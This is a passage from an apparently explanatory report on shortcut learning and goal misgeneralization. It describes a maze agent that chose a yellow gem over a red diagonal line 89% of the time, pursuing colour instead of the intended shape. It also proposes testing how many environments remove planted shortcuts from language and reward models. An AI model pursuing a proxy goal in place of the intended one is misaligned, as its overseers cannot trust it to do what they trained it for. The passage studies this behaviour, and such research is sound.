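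Adding environments that vary only the target's position would not expose a shortcut based on another feature. In a second version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour rather than shape.

### The missing test on large models

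There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that measure how many environments it takes to remove shortcuts from a fully trained language model or from a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during its training. Grunenwald and colleagues come closest with a text study that uses a frozen DistilBERT of about 66 million parameters, but they leave fully trained language models to future work. A direct test would plant perhaps 50 shortcuts that vary independently in the training data and add environments until the model stopped using any of them. If relying on few features reduces the number of environments needed, the model should stop using the shortcuts well before the 51st environment.
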